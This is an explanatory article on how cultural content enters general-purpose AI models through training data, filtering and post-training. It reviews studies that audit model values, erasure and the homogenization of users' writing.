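# The Ethics of Building Cultural Content into General-Purpose AI Models

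## What cultural content is and how it enters a model

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and used for many different tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on foundation models. People in very different societies use the same few models, and many of their questions concern how people live, such as what to bring to a funeral, how to address a professor, or whether a grown son owes his parents obedience. A useful answer has to draw on some group's customs, manners or values. Cultural content is anything in a model that reflects a group's way of life, and the ethical debate is about what developers should do about it.

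### What researchers mean by culture

Research on culture in large language models has no agreed definition of culture. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee et al., 2024) reviewed 90 papers on the subject and found that none explicitly defined the word.

Research in this area uses "culture" in three senses. The first is knowledge, such as the foods, holidays, traditions and symbols that someone from a place can recall. The second is shared values and attitudes, the kind that opinion surveys measure. Anthropologists tend to prefer a third sense, in which culture is something people do. It includes how they tell a story, run a meeting or pay respect, and it varies with the speaker, the audience and the occasion. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) drew these distinctions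 from a close reading of 20 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. It found that most of the prominent ones treat culture as facts or survey answers. The paper also has a category for tests of stereotyping, which has more to do with harm to groups than with what culture is.

Anthropologists also distinguish thin from thick description. A thin description records what an outsider could observe, such as wedding guests handing over cash in an envelope. A thick description adds what the guests take the amount to express and who would feel insulted by too little. A test with fixed answers can check thin descriptions far more easily than thick ones.

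Most studies therefore measure a proxy, something countable that stands in for culture. Of the 90 papers that Adilazuarda and colleagues read, 37 used region, 35 used language and 17 used both. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) found the same practice across more than 50 papers, with food, rituals and values surveys as further proxies. Studies mostly overlook minorities within a country. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a review of 105 cultural benchmarks in which 97.1% focused on majority groups. So when a study reports that a model does badly on "Indonesian culture", it usually means that the model did badly on questions about Indonesia, or in Indonesian. Whether such proxies are good enough is disputed.

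### Four kinds of cultural content

For a developer deciding what a model should contain, it helps to divide the material by how it can go wrong.

A user who asks what happens at a Punjabi wedding wants facts about customs. These customs vary by family and town, but someone who has attended a few such weddings can check whether the answer is right.

The right response to a request for help wording a condolence letter to a colleague's widow depends on how things are expressed, including how directly the letter names the death and whether it mentions God. A letter with no false statements can still read as cold or presumptuous.

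Whether to marry against one's parents' wishes is a question of values. No reference work settles it, and members of one family may disagree about it. Even an answer that lists considerations on both sides gives a particular weight to the parents' objection.

Restricted knowledge differs from other kinds of cultural content. Suppose a user asks for the text of a ceremonial story that a community tells only to its initiated members. The more faithful the text, the greater the wrong from the community's point of view, so better data, the usual remedy for mistakes about weddings or letters, does not help. The categories of AlKhamissi and colleagues have no obvious place for such material, and a benchmark normally rewards a model for producing the answer.

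Real requests mix these kinds. Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2024), in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way*, imagine an eleven-year-old in Romania who asks an AI system for male role models and gets the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, on the ground that he played a significant role in the country's history. The historical claim is true, but calling him a role model is a value judgement that his importance does not justify.

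### How the content gets in

Training has two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and repeatedly predicts the next word or fragment of a word. After each round of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct word or fragment more likely. Whatever is common in the text tends to become likely in the output. If most accounts of weddings in the text mention a white dress, the model will tend to include one when a user asks for a wedding scene without naming a country. A model's default is what its output states or takes for granted when the user has given no cultural context.

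Developers first choose the text to train a model on, and they commonly start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive leaves out pages that require a login, including a lot of social media (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026). Its mix of languages also poorly reflects what the world's people speak. According to figures in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), English accounts for 42.1% of pages and 18.5% of speakers, Chinese for 5.6% of pages and 14.3% of speakers, and Arabic for 0.7% and 4.1%.

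Developers have then shifted the mix further toward English. About 90% of the training documents for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, were in English. Few companies publish such figures, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimated them by having each of several downloadable models write 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and using the languages of the passages as a guide to the training data. A much larger share of the passages was in English than of Common Crawl. When the paper compared models on tests about Japan, scores rose with the amount of computing used to train on Japanese text, while total training computing predicted them poorly. Scores varied widely around this trend, but the result is evidence against the hope that a bigger English-language model will pick up Japanese customs incidentally.

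Developers then discard duplicates, along with pages that an automatic filter scores as low-quality or offensive. Quality filters that use Wikipedia and similar sources as their standard tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, studied how data filtering affects African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. The widely used corpus C4 exists in versions with and without a block list of offensive terms, so the list's effect can be measured. By the study's counts, the block list removed roughly 8% of all documents and 37% of those that a classifier had labelled as African American Language. The classifier is crude, since native speakers who checked a sample of the labelled texts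 found features of the variety in fewer than half, and many of the rest were lists of search terms and artists' names. Most of the 16 filters the researchers tested were still more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American Language.

People often disagree with such filters about which sentences to remove. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed, so the figure overstates how often filters are wrong in ordinary use.

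Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant: developers show it example answers, collect ratings of competing answers, and reward it for answers that pass some check. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four fairly small models through this stage, testing them at intervals on 550 questions about contested topics. Most of the change in the values the models expressed came early, from the example answers. On immigration, examples from real chatbot conversations raised one model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. A set of machine-written examples left the same model's neutrality almost unchanged and raised its support for immigration by 0.15. Later training on ratings usually had little effect, because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets express nearly the same values. When the researchers built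 pairs of answers that clearly differed in values, this training could also change the values a model expressed.

Training can exaggerate an imbalance of opinions in the data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers from pairs of American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in eleven proportions from 0 to 100%. On the questions covered in training, the models gave the larger group's answers more often than its share of the data warranted. Most of this exaggeration disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, though they still favored the group with more data. Nobody has shown that the effect is as large between countries as between American political parties. Still, a developer cannot assume that a 70:30 mix of views in the data will produce a 70:30 mix in the answers.

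*Hidden Consensus* (2026), which deals with feedback from Malaysia, points out that pooling the ratings can also discard readings of a situation that local people find acceptable, because a single combined score keeps only the winner. A model may then have the facts about Malaysia right but follow one dominant view of what is proper.

Developers also write rules about what a model should refuse and how it should treat sensitive subjects. They apply these rules through examples and ratings, and through guardrails, separate models that check prompts and answers during use. Who writes the rules affects what a guardrail flags. Meta derived the fourteen risk categories of its Llama Guard from its own usage policy, while Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics. Stranisci and colleagues ran both on sentences that had passed every pretraining filter they tested. Intellectual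 property and privacy made up 68.6% of Llama Guard's flags, and political sensitivity made up 22.8% of Qwen3Guard's. Across the whole sample, agreement between the two was 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Finally, cultural content can enter through the conversation itself. A company can place standing instructions ahead of the user's words, the user can mention living in Lagos, and a search tool can add retrieved documents, such as a local newspaper article or a religious ruling, to the text the model works from. None of this alters the trained model, and the user may not know that the company or search tool has added text. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. Biderman, Khan and colleagues recount this in *Position* (2026) and regard it as a patch that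 left the underlying bias in place.

### The culture funnel

In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much cultural content each stage of training offers. They work at Cohere Labs, the research arm of Cohere, which sells multilingual models. A finding that common training data are short of cultural content suits the company's business, though the team has released its 5.6 million labelled samples for others to check. The researchers used one of Cohere's own models to label each sample as cultural or not, using the categories of AlKhamissi and colleagues plus a general one for things like food, holidays and translation.

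| Dataset | Use | Share tagged as cultural |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining, web text | 64.99% |
| Dolci Instruct | Post-training, example answers | 12.06% |
| UltraFeedback | Post-training, rated answers | 17.89% |
| OpenThoughts | Post-training, reasoning examples | 0.76% |
| Aya Dataset | Post-training, examples from a multilingual community | 67.99% |
| PRISM | Post-training, ratings from a multilingual community | 50.30% |
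| ShareLM | Real conversations with AI models | 23.92% |

The share of cultural content drops clearly after pretraining, but it is higher in the rated answers than in the example answers, so it does not narrow at every stage like the funnel Sahu and colleagues describe. Subject matter explains a good part of the drop. Mathematics makes up about 42% of the tagged Dolci samples and 89% of OpenThoughts, and hardly any of it refers to a way of life.

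Part of the drop may also come from how it was measured. The researchers tagged whole documents in the pretraining data but only the prompts in the post-training data, and a long web page is much more likely to mention a festival than a one-line request is. Even within the humanities and arts, the share falls from 88% in CulturaX to 49% in Dolci, and nobody can tell how much of that fall is real. The tags are also noisy. Agreement between the tagging model and the majority of human annotators on the cultural label ranged from 0.11 to 0.61 by language, where 1 is perfect, and agreement among the annotators was little better.

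Comparisons among the later datasets are safer because their figures are all based on prompts. Prompts from real users involve cultural matters more often than those in Dolci or UltraFeedback. The Aya Dataset, which serves the same purpose as Dolci, has more than five times its cultural share, so a low share is not inherent to post-training. The share depends on who writes the examples and for what purpose.

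The team also tested a remedy that takes little effort, which is to label the data without otherwise changing them. They fine-tuned a small base model on about 3.1 million examples with tags attached to the prompts and answers (fine-tuning is the part of post-training that uses example answers). Compared with the same training without tags, accuracy rose by 8.0 points on NormAd, which tests whether a model can judge if everyday behaviour is acceptable in a given country, by 6.0 on BBQ, a test of stereotyping, and by 2.3 on a multilingual test of general knowledge. Accuracy on school mathematics did not change, and accuracy on BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge, fell by 1.0 point. Cohere's own summary of 19 August, *The Culture Funnel* (2026), lists the three gains but omits the loss.

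That pattern makes some sense, since a label can help a model use what the data already contain but adds no new facts about anyone's customs. However, the test does not isolate the effect of cultural labels, because the tags also gave the subject, task, language and place, any of which might have produced the gains. The more obvious approach, further training a finished model on only the culturally tagged 15% of the examples, did worse. It raised the NormAd score by 0.2 points and lowered the mathematics score by 5.0.

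### Why leaving culture alone is also a choice

A model can acquire cultural defaults even if its developer adds no cultural content and wants it to be neutral. In English, for example, it must spell the word "colour" or "color". Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, traced American and British forms through the stages of development. American forms predominated in all six pretraining corpora and all 21 post-training datasets they examined, and made up 76.17% of the occurrences in the post-training data. Models mostly wrote American English when the prompt didn't specify a variety, and a request for British English shifted the balance without reliably removing the default. Models have default values too, and *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) concludes from earlier tests that model output is "not culturally neutral".

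Unlike with spelling, a model can sometimes stay neutral on values, but this neutrality also comes from training data. In the experiments of Bhatia and colleagues, the neutral stance on immigration came from a particular set of example answers. People also disagree about which answers are neutral. An answer that treats marriage as the user's own decision, with the parents' wishes as one consideration among several, conflicts with the view that the decision belongs to the family.

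A model trained on human text is never culturally empty, so a developer who does nothing keeps whatever defaults the data produced. This does not mean that developers should add cultural content. They may do it badly, and a company that deliberately installs a value is arguably more responsible for it than one whose model learned it from the web.

This raises three questions. Should developers deliberately add cultural content, and if so, which kinds? How do the outputs of widely used models affect what people have in common, such as their ways of writing, their beliefs and their words for their experience? And who should decide: developers, governments, the communities whose culture it is, or the public?

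## Finding out what a model already carries

Filters, example answers and ratings all change what a model keeps from its training text, so a developer cannot work out the model's default values from the data alone. Researchers usually test the finished model instead, by giving it an opinion survey that people in many countries have already answered and seeing whose answers are closest to the model's. Many use the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey whose seventh round ran from 2017 to 2022.

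### Placing a model on a map of countries

Later researchers have built on a version of this test from *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2024). It starts with ten survey questions on topics such as happiness, trust, national pride and signing petitions. Principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to go together, condenses each person's ten answers into two numbers. One runs from "survival" values, which put physical and economic security first, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and having a say in public life. The other runs from traditional to secular values. Averaging the two numbers over a country's respondents gives that country a point on a two-dimensional map.

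The model then gets the same ten questions, with an instruction to reply with a number only, and the same calculation turns its replies into a point. It is odd to ask a chatbot how happy it is, but the reply is one of the ten that fix its position. Finally, the researchers measure the straight-line distance between the model's point (x₁, y₁) and a country's point (x₂, y₂):

d = √[(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²]

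Tao and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and all of them gave answers resembling those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the prompt named a country to answer for, the three newest models' answers moved closer to the real survey answers for 71–81% of countries and territories.

Those models are now old, and they all came from one company. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on five models that anyone can download. With no country in the prompt, all five landed close together on the self-expression side of the map. The team then put "You are a citizen of" and a country's name before each question. Next, they used a program to rewrite that instruction repeatedly to shrink the distance for some countries, and measured the result on the others.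 The table gives the average distance to all countries, and its last column shows the most successful of four tuning set-ups.

| Model | No country named | Country named | Machine-tuned instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

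The large distances measured when the prompt names no country are weak evidence of bias by themselves. A model has one default position and countries are spread across the map, so the average distance would be sizeable wherever that position was. Stronger evidence comes from where the models cluster and which countries they move closer to when the prompt names them. With a tuned instruction, GPT-OSS 120B moved only 0.14 closer to the United States but 4.29 closer to Jordan, because its default was already near the American position.

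A short distance shows only that a model can imitate average Jordanian answers to ten multiple-choice questions in English, a limit that Eren and colleagues acknowledge. It does not show that the model gives good advice to Jordanians.

A model can also score well by luck. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) scored models' answers for different countries on six dimensions of culture. The answers for all countries bunched near the middle of almost every dimension, while the real countries were much more spread out. A country that really is near the middle will therefore look well represented even if the model has barely adjusted to it. To address this, the paper proposes a score that also accounts for how far the model's answers for a country are from the global average.

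### An audit of advice

People ask chatbots for advice more often than they ask them survey questions. For *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on behalf of users from ten countries. (The developers of all three have since released newer models.) In one dilemma, the user's family has found a suitable spouse, but the user feels no emotional connection to the person. Some prompts were in English and some in the country's main language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other AI models then rated each of the 840 answers from 1, strongly collectivist, to 5, strongly individualist.

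To compare this advice with local values, the audit pairs each dilemma with a World Values Survey question and converts the country's average answer, x, to the same scale:

survey value = 1 + 4 × (x − lowest possible answer) ÷ (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

The gap is the advice score minus the survey value. A positive gap means the advice is more individualist than the survey would predict. For Nigeria, the advice averaged 3.91 over the ten dilemmas and the survey values 2.05, so the published gap, allowing for rounding, is +1.85. The audit also lists a survey mean of 1.94 for Nigeria, which counts each of the five survey questions once. The gap counts some questions two or three times because several dilemmas share a question. The last two columns below are calculated from the audit's country tables.

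| Country | Survey mean, five questions | Survey value, ten dilemmas | Advice score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1.94 | 2.05 | 3.91 | +1.85 |
| Russia | 2.73 | 2.76 | 3.96 | +1.19 |
| India | 2.08 | 2.22 | 3.04 | +0.82 |
| United States | 3.52 | 3.58 | 4.23 | +0.65 |
| Japan | 4.07 | 4.11 | 3.68 | −0.43 |

Jeripity Venkata reports an average gap of +0.76 and concludes that the models give Western, individualist advice to people whose societies put family and community first. He describes the gap as largest for Nigeria and India, but in the paper's tables the gaps for Russia and China (about +1.2 each) are larger than India's. Americans also got advice more individualist than their survey answers, so it is hard to describe the models as simply passing on American values.

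Japan is the only country with a negative gap. Japanese respondents look individualist in the survey, yet the models advised Japanese users as if they were more group-minded. Jeripity Venkata takes this as a sign that the models learned an outdated stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and conformist. If so, a developer who tuned a model to be "more Japanese" might only strengthen the stereotype.

However, the survey side of the comparison is faulty, because only the question on religion matches the audit's description. The audit pairs the two marriage dilemmas with Q45, which it describes as a question about divorce, but in the World Values Survey questionnaire Q45 asks whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. The question described as being about authority is about confidence in the government, the one on gender roles is about confidence in universities, and the one on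 obedience asks whether men make better business executives than women.

This looks like more than a labelling mistake, because the audit's values for Q45 follow the survey answers about authority. In the World Values Survey (2023) file for Japan, 80.6% of respondents called greater respect for authority a bad thing, and the audit gives Japan the most individualist value possible, 5.00. In the World Values Survey (2024) file for Nigeria, 90.6% called it a good thing, and the audit gives Nigeria 1.00. So the audit apparently judged advice about marriage against opinions about authority.

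The printed values do not fit the formula, either. A score of 5.00 for Japan would require every Japanese respondent to call greater respect for authority a bad thing, but 16.7% said they did not mind. The formula gives about 4.6 for Japan and 1.2 for Nigeria when applied to the unweighted counts. For American confidence in government, it gives about 3.6 from the World Values Survey answers, but the audit prints 4.10. The most likely explanation is that the audit set the ends of the scale at the lowest and highest country averages instead of the lowest and highest possible answers.

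The stretching helps produce the Japanese reversal. Japan has a survey value of 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas, and no advice can score above 5, so the gap on those four can only be zero or negative. Nigeria has a value of 1.00 on both marriage dilemmas, so its gap there can only be zero or positive. This audit is not good evidence that the models stereotype Japan, though they may well do so.

The advice scores do not depend on the survey and are still informative. The average advice was on the individualist side of the midpoint for every country, though only just for India. One of the judging models also rated how strongly each answer stressed personal autonomy, and its ratings averaged about 4.6 out of 5. Stating a nationality also made a difference. For English prompts on behalf of Nigerians, the average score fell from 4.17 to 3.77 when the user said they were from Nigeria.

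Even these scores have two weaknesses. The judges were AI models that were given the user's country, and nobody from the ten countries checked their ratings. The wording of the dilemmas also favors one answer. The student whose parents chose the degree feels "suffocated every day", and the newly married woman writes that she does not want to give up her career. A model that sides with such users may be responding to what they clearly want, and some of their relatives might give the same advice.

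### Places that go missing

A model can leave a culture out or reduce it to one or two themes. Researchers call both erasure, and a survey of values cannot show either. Qadri, Davani and colleagues, all at Google, measured both in the company's own models from 2022 and 2023 (*Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, 2025).

To measure simplification, researchers asked the model PaLM to describe 50 cities, using five versions of the request and collecting ten answers to each, for a total of 2,500 descriptions. Three raters marked the themes in each description, such as history, geography, culture or the economy, and a theme counted if at least two of them marked it. Eight of the ten cities whose descriptions mentioned culture most often were in the West, while nine of the ten whose descriptions mentioned it least often were in Africa or Asia. The pattern was roughly reversed for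 economic themes, where seven of the top ten cities were African or Asian.

The model used the economic theme in 19.96% of its descriptions of African cities, a higher share than for any other continent. It used the cultural theme slightly more often, in 21.42% of them, but this was significantly less often than for cities in Europe, North America or Latin America.

The team tested for omission by asking PaLM 2 travel questions, such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?" They combined seven interests with four kinds of application and collected ten answers for each combination, or 280 responses in all. Eight of the world's 22 regions never came up: Central, Western and Eastern Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean, Polynesia, Melanesia and Micronesia. Southern Europe appeared in 48.9% of responses, Western Europe in 41.1% and Eastern Asia in 40.7%. Even within favoured regions, the model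 suggested few places. Every mention of Northern Europe was London, and 94% of mentions of Western Europe were Paris. Southern Asia came up mainly when the user wanted a spiritual journey.

Whether these patterns amount to erasure depends on what the model should have recommended. Northern Africa appeared in 2.9% of responses, and so did Australia and New Zealand. If a low count were enough to show erasure, the model would have erased Australia and New Zealand as much as Northern Africa.

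Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, try to make such judgements explicit. On their definition, erasure is a de-emphasis of something in comparison with a better alternative. Whoever alleges it has to specify six things:

- what the output de-emphasises
- where the de-emphasis appears, such as in a set of travel tips
- which social or historical pattern the output should not repeat
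- what information the output ought to reflect
- what a better output would look like
- how the actual output falls short of it

Marrakech differs from Sydney because Western media have long portrayed Africa as a place without much culture, and there is no similar record for Australia. Qadri and colleagues describe this history in detail but never say what a better output would be, so Liu, Goel and colleagues have to infer that it would give equal amounts of cultural information about every place. That standard is debatable for travel advice, which might reasonably reflect what a city offers a particular visitor. It seems more plausible for a general description of a city, so the study's evidence of simplification better supports calling the result erasure.

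### Do the measures measure anything?

A survey audit assumes that the model has a stable leaning. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested this and two related assumptions: that closeness to a culture on a few issues predicts closeness on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model take a given culture's perspective. Measured preferences shifted with the format of the questions, closeness on some issues poorly predicted closeness on others, and the models responded erratically to prompts asking for a cultural perspective. A researcher who ran only a few tests, or reported only some of them, could make the same model look well or badly aligned with a culture.

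In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) asked Google's 2022 models how important religion was in the respondent's life, and then how *unimportant* it was. A person with a settled view would give equivalent answers to both, but the models did not. Newer models may be more consistent. Johnson got more reliable results by asking each question in many wordings and averaging the answers. The map studies also average over wordings, but they vary only the description of the respondent, such as "typical person" or "world citizen", so their results may still depend on how they phrased the questions.

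Averages also hide disagreement, however well the questions are worded. Suppose half the people in one country answer 1 on a five-point scale and half answer 5, while everyone in another country answers 3. A model that always answers 3 would match both averages exactly, even though nobody in the first country gave that answer.

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, measured agreement directly using cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology. The method correlates each respondent's answers with everyone else's and calculates how much of the resulting pattern a single shared set of answers could explain. A larger share means a stronger consensus. The method also estimates the consensus answers, giving more weight to respondents who agree more with the group. Pothugunta and Lalor applied it once to World Values Survey respondents and once to ten models,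 which answered on behalf of ten countries with six prompts each.

The results varied widely by subject. On religion, the models' consensus answers matched the human ones on at least 80% of questions, but the models' consensus was stronger, with a shared set of answers explaining about 17 percentage points more than it did among people. Consensus on corruption was also stronger among the models than among people. On science and technology, the models agreed with one another more than people did, but their consensus matched the human one on fewer than half the questions. On happiness, consensus was weaker among the models than among people, by 30 points in the five ethnically more uniform countries.

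The exaggerated agreement may come partly from the choice of models. Half of the ten belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and related models are likely to answer alike. Most of the ten are also fairly old. Still, the study shows why an audit should report how varied a model's answers are as well as their average.

### Tests written from the inside

In most of these studies, outsiders did the judging. AI models rated the advice to Nigerians, and eleven professional raters in India labelled the descriptions of Lima and Lagos. In the alternative, thick evaluation (named after the anthropologists' thick description), members of a culture judge a model's answers and explain their judgement, including what an answer would mean to people there and who might take offence. The judgements are slow and expensive to collect, and members of the same culture will often disagree. But a developer can learn more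 from an explained disagreement than from a score, for instance that a condolence letter suits older relatives but would sound stiff to younger ones.

For *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) hired nine Portuguese undergraduates to write questions that anyone who grew up in Portugal could answer, such as which town is the capital of stone soup. The 327 accepted questions never mention Portugal, because people talking to a chatbot rarely state their own country. Branco and colleagues avoided opinion surveys because, they argue, surveys sort people by things like class and education, while what a group regards as its culture is often shared across those divisions, as the love of fado music is in Portugal. Although insiders wrote the test, it still gives a thin picture of the culture because each question has one short factual answer.

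The team ran the test twice, once with the questions alone and once with an instruction to assume a Portuguese cultural context. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 35.78% right without the instruction and 77.68% with it. The model evidently had a lot of information about Portugal but did not treat questions in European Portuguese as questions about Portugal. The instruction made no real difference on a Portuguese version of BLEnD, the test of everyday knowledge that Sahu and colleagues also used, because many of its questions already name the country.

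Further training on Portuguese seems to have changed the model's default answers more than its knowledge. Gervásio 70B, a version of Llama adapted to Portuguese, beat the original Llama by 14 points on the plain questions (39.76% to 25.69%). When the instruction was added, the original scored slightly higher (63.30% to 60.86%).

The low scores on the plain questions are partly deliberate, since the guidelines called for questions that ChatGPT and similar models would get wrong. The questions also had to have different answers in Brazil and other Portuguese-speaking countries, so an answer for the wrong country could not be right by accident. The 42-point jump is more informative than the low scores because it comes from the same model on the same questions.

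### What a developer can rely on

Despite the criticism, the evidence supports the claim that models have cultural defaults and that these are closer to some countries than to others. On the map of values, ten models from three companies fell on the same side. Both map studies used the same ten questions and would share any flaw in them, but the advice scores, which come from a different kind of test, also show an individualist tilt. "Western bias" is too broad a name for this pattern, because Gemini's default failed users in Portugal, a Western country, on most of the test questions.

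There is also good evidence that naming a country usually brings a model's answers closer to that country, as it did with survey answers and with facts about Portugal. But it may fail for any particular country. Khan and colleagues got erratic results, which is a reason to check each one.

Present evidence does not support precise gaps or rankings, such as the claim that a model is 1.85 points too individualist for Nigerians or that it serves Indians worse than Russians. Even a sound measurement would not settle whether a model ought to match the local average, which is a question of values.

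The erasure findings are well supported for the models that Qadri and colleagues tested, but those models are more than three years old. A developer could easily check whether a current model shows the same erasure, since the travel test needs only 280 responses.

The Portuguese results also suggest testing every model with and without the user's country named, because the two kinds of failure need different remedies. A model that fails even when the prompt names the country probably lacks the knowledge, and better data may help. More facts about Portugal will do little for a model that fails only when the country is left out. It would do better to infer the country from clues such as the user's variety of Portuguese, or to ask.

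## Whether model outputs make people's expression more alike

A model whose defaults suit Americans better than Nigerians may give Nigerians poorer answers. If Nigerians also adopt its wording in their letters and emails, the model may gradually change how they write. Homogenization is a fall in the variety of what different people write, think or believe. Most of the evidence concerns writing, which researchers can collect and compare far more easily than thoughts.

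### How favouring likely wording narrows variety

Suppose people end their condolence letters in one of three ways: 60% offer help, 30% share a memory of the dead person and 10% quote a prayer. A model that reproduced these shares exactly would not narrow anything. But generative models tend to overproduce whatever is most common in their training data, a failure that Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, discusses under the name of mode collapse. Squaring each share and dividing by the total gives a simple picture of it:

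| Ending | Share among people | Share squared | Share in the model's letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of help | 60% | 0.36 | 0.36 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 78% |
| Memory | 30% | 0.09 | 0.09 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 20% |
| Prayer | 10% | 0.01 | 0.01 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 2% |

The chance that two randomly chosen letters end the same way rises from 46% to 65%. If a later model were trained on these letters and squared the shares again, 94% of its letters would offer help and fewer than one in a thousand would quote a prayer.

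Each of these letters may be good on its own, and the loss appears only when someone compares many of them. The loss may also be uneven. If the people who quote a prayer mostly belong to one religious minority, the model has nearly dropped that minority's custom while making the majority's more common. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) argues that rarer forms could disappear from whole languages in this way, as the outputs of one model become training data for the next. The paper predicts this loss but does not measure it.

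### Shared and personalized assistants

People can ignore or rewrite what a model suggests, so the effect also depends on how they respond. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, describe this mathematically. Each writer has a preferred style, meaning a set of frequencies for various words and constructions. After long use of an assistant, the writer's actual style settles at

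(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × assistant's style

where λ runs from 0, for a writer who ignores the assistant, to 1, for one who copies it completely. The assistant can be the same for everyone or personalized, and it can also learn from what its users write. For a personalized assistant, ρ is the share of this learning that comes from the writer's own texts, and the rest comes from all users.

If everyone has the same λ, a shared assistant shrinks the difference between any two writers to (1 − λ) times its original size. A personalized one shrinks it less, to (1 − λ) ÷ (1 − ρλ) times. The table applies these formulas to an invented case in which writer A prefers to mention God in 70% of condolence letters and writer B in 10%. Both have a λ of 0.5, and they contribute equally to any retraining.

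| Assistant | Writer A | Writer B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| Shared, always mentions God in 20% of letters | 45% | 15% | 30 points |
| Shared, retrained on users' letters | 55% | 25% | 30 points |
| Personalized, ρ = 0.5 | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Personalized, ρ = 1 | 70% | 10% | 60 points |

Retraining a shared assistant on its users' letters changes the style they converge on, but not how similar their writing becomes. It also moves that style toward the people who write the most. If people like A supplied only a tenth of the letters, they would fall from 70% to 43%, while people like B would rise only from 10% to 13%.

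Thejaswi and colleagues also ask why writers would conform. A writer who adopts the standard style sounds more polished, but everyone else then stands out a little less from that writer. In the simplest version of their model, conforming leaves an individual better off when its benefit exceeds the value of standing out, but it leaves the group better off only when the benefit is more than twice that value. Between those two thresholds, everybody conforms even though they would all be better off if nobody did. If nobody cares about standing out, convergence does no harm in this model, and clearer writing is simply a benefit.

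The model covers only style, its numbers are not estimates from real writers, and it omits other influences on writing, such as colleagues and books. Personalization has an advantage only if the assistant learns the user's style. An assistant that stores only the user's name and job would behave like a shared assistant.

### An experiment with Indian and American writers

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) tested whether real writers conform, and to whose style. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online who had each lived in only one country. Each person wrote four short pieces in English: one each on a favourite food, a public figure, and a festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 24 Indians and 29 Americans to write without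 suggestions. The others saw GPT-4o's suggestions of up to ten words as they typed and could accept or ignore them.

The researchers compared the texts using an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content and wording get similar lists. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, where 1 is a perfect match. Texts from the same country also became more alike, but by a smaller amount.

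The researchers then trained a classifier to predict each writer's country. Its accuracy was 90.6% on texts that people wrote alone and 83.5% on texts they wrote with suggestions. For just the emails, which did not call for Indian dishes or American holidays, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Since 36 of the 65 people who saw suggestions were Indian, guessing "Indian" every time would have been 55% accurate. The classifier therefore detected almost no sign of the writer's country in emails written with suggestions, though it had very few emails to learn from.

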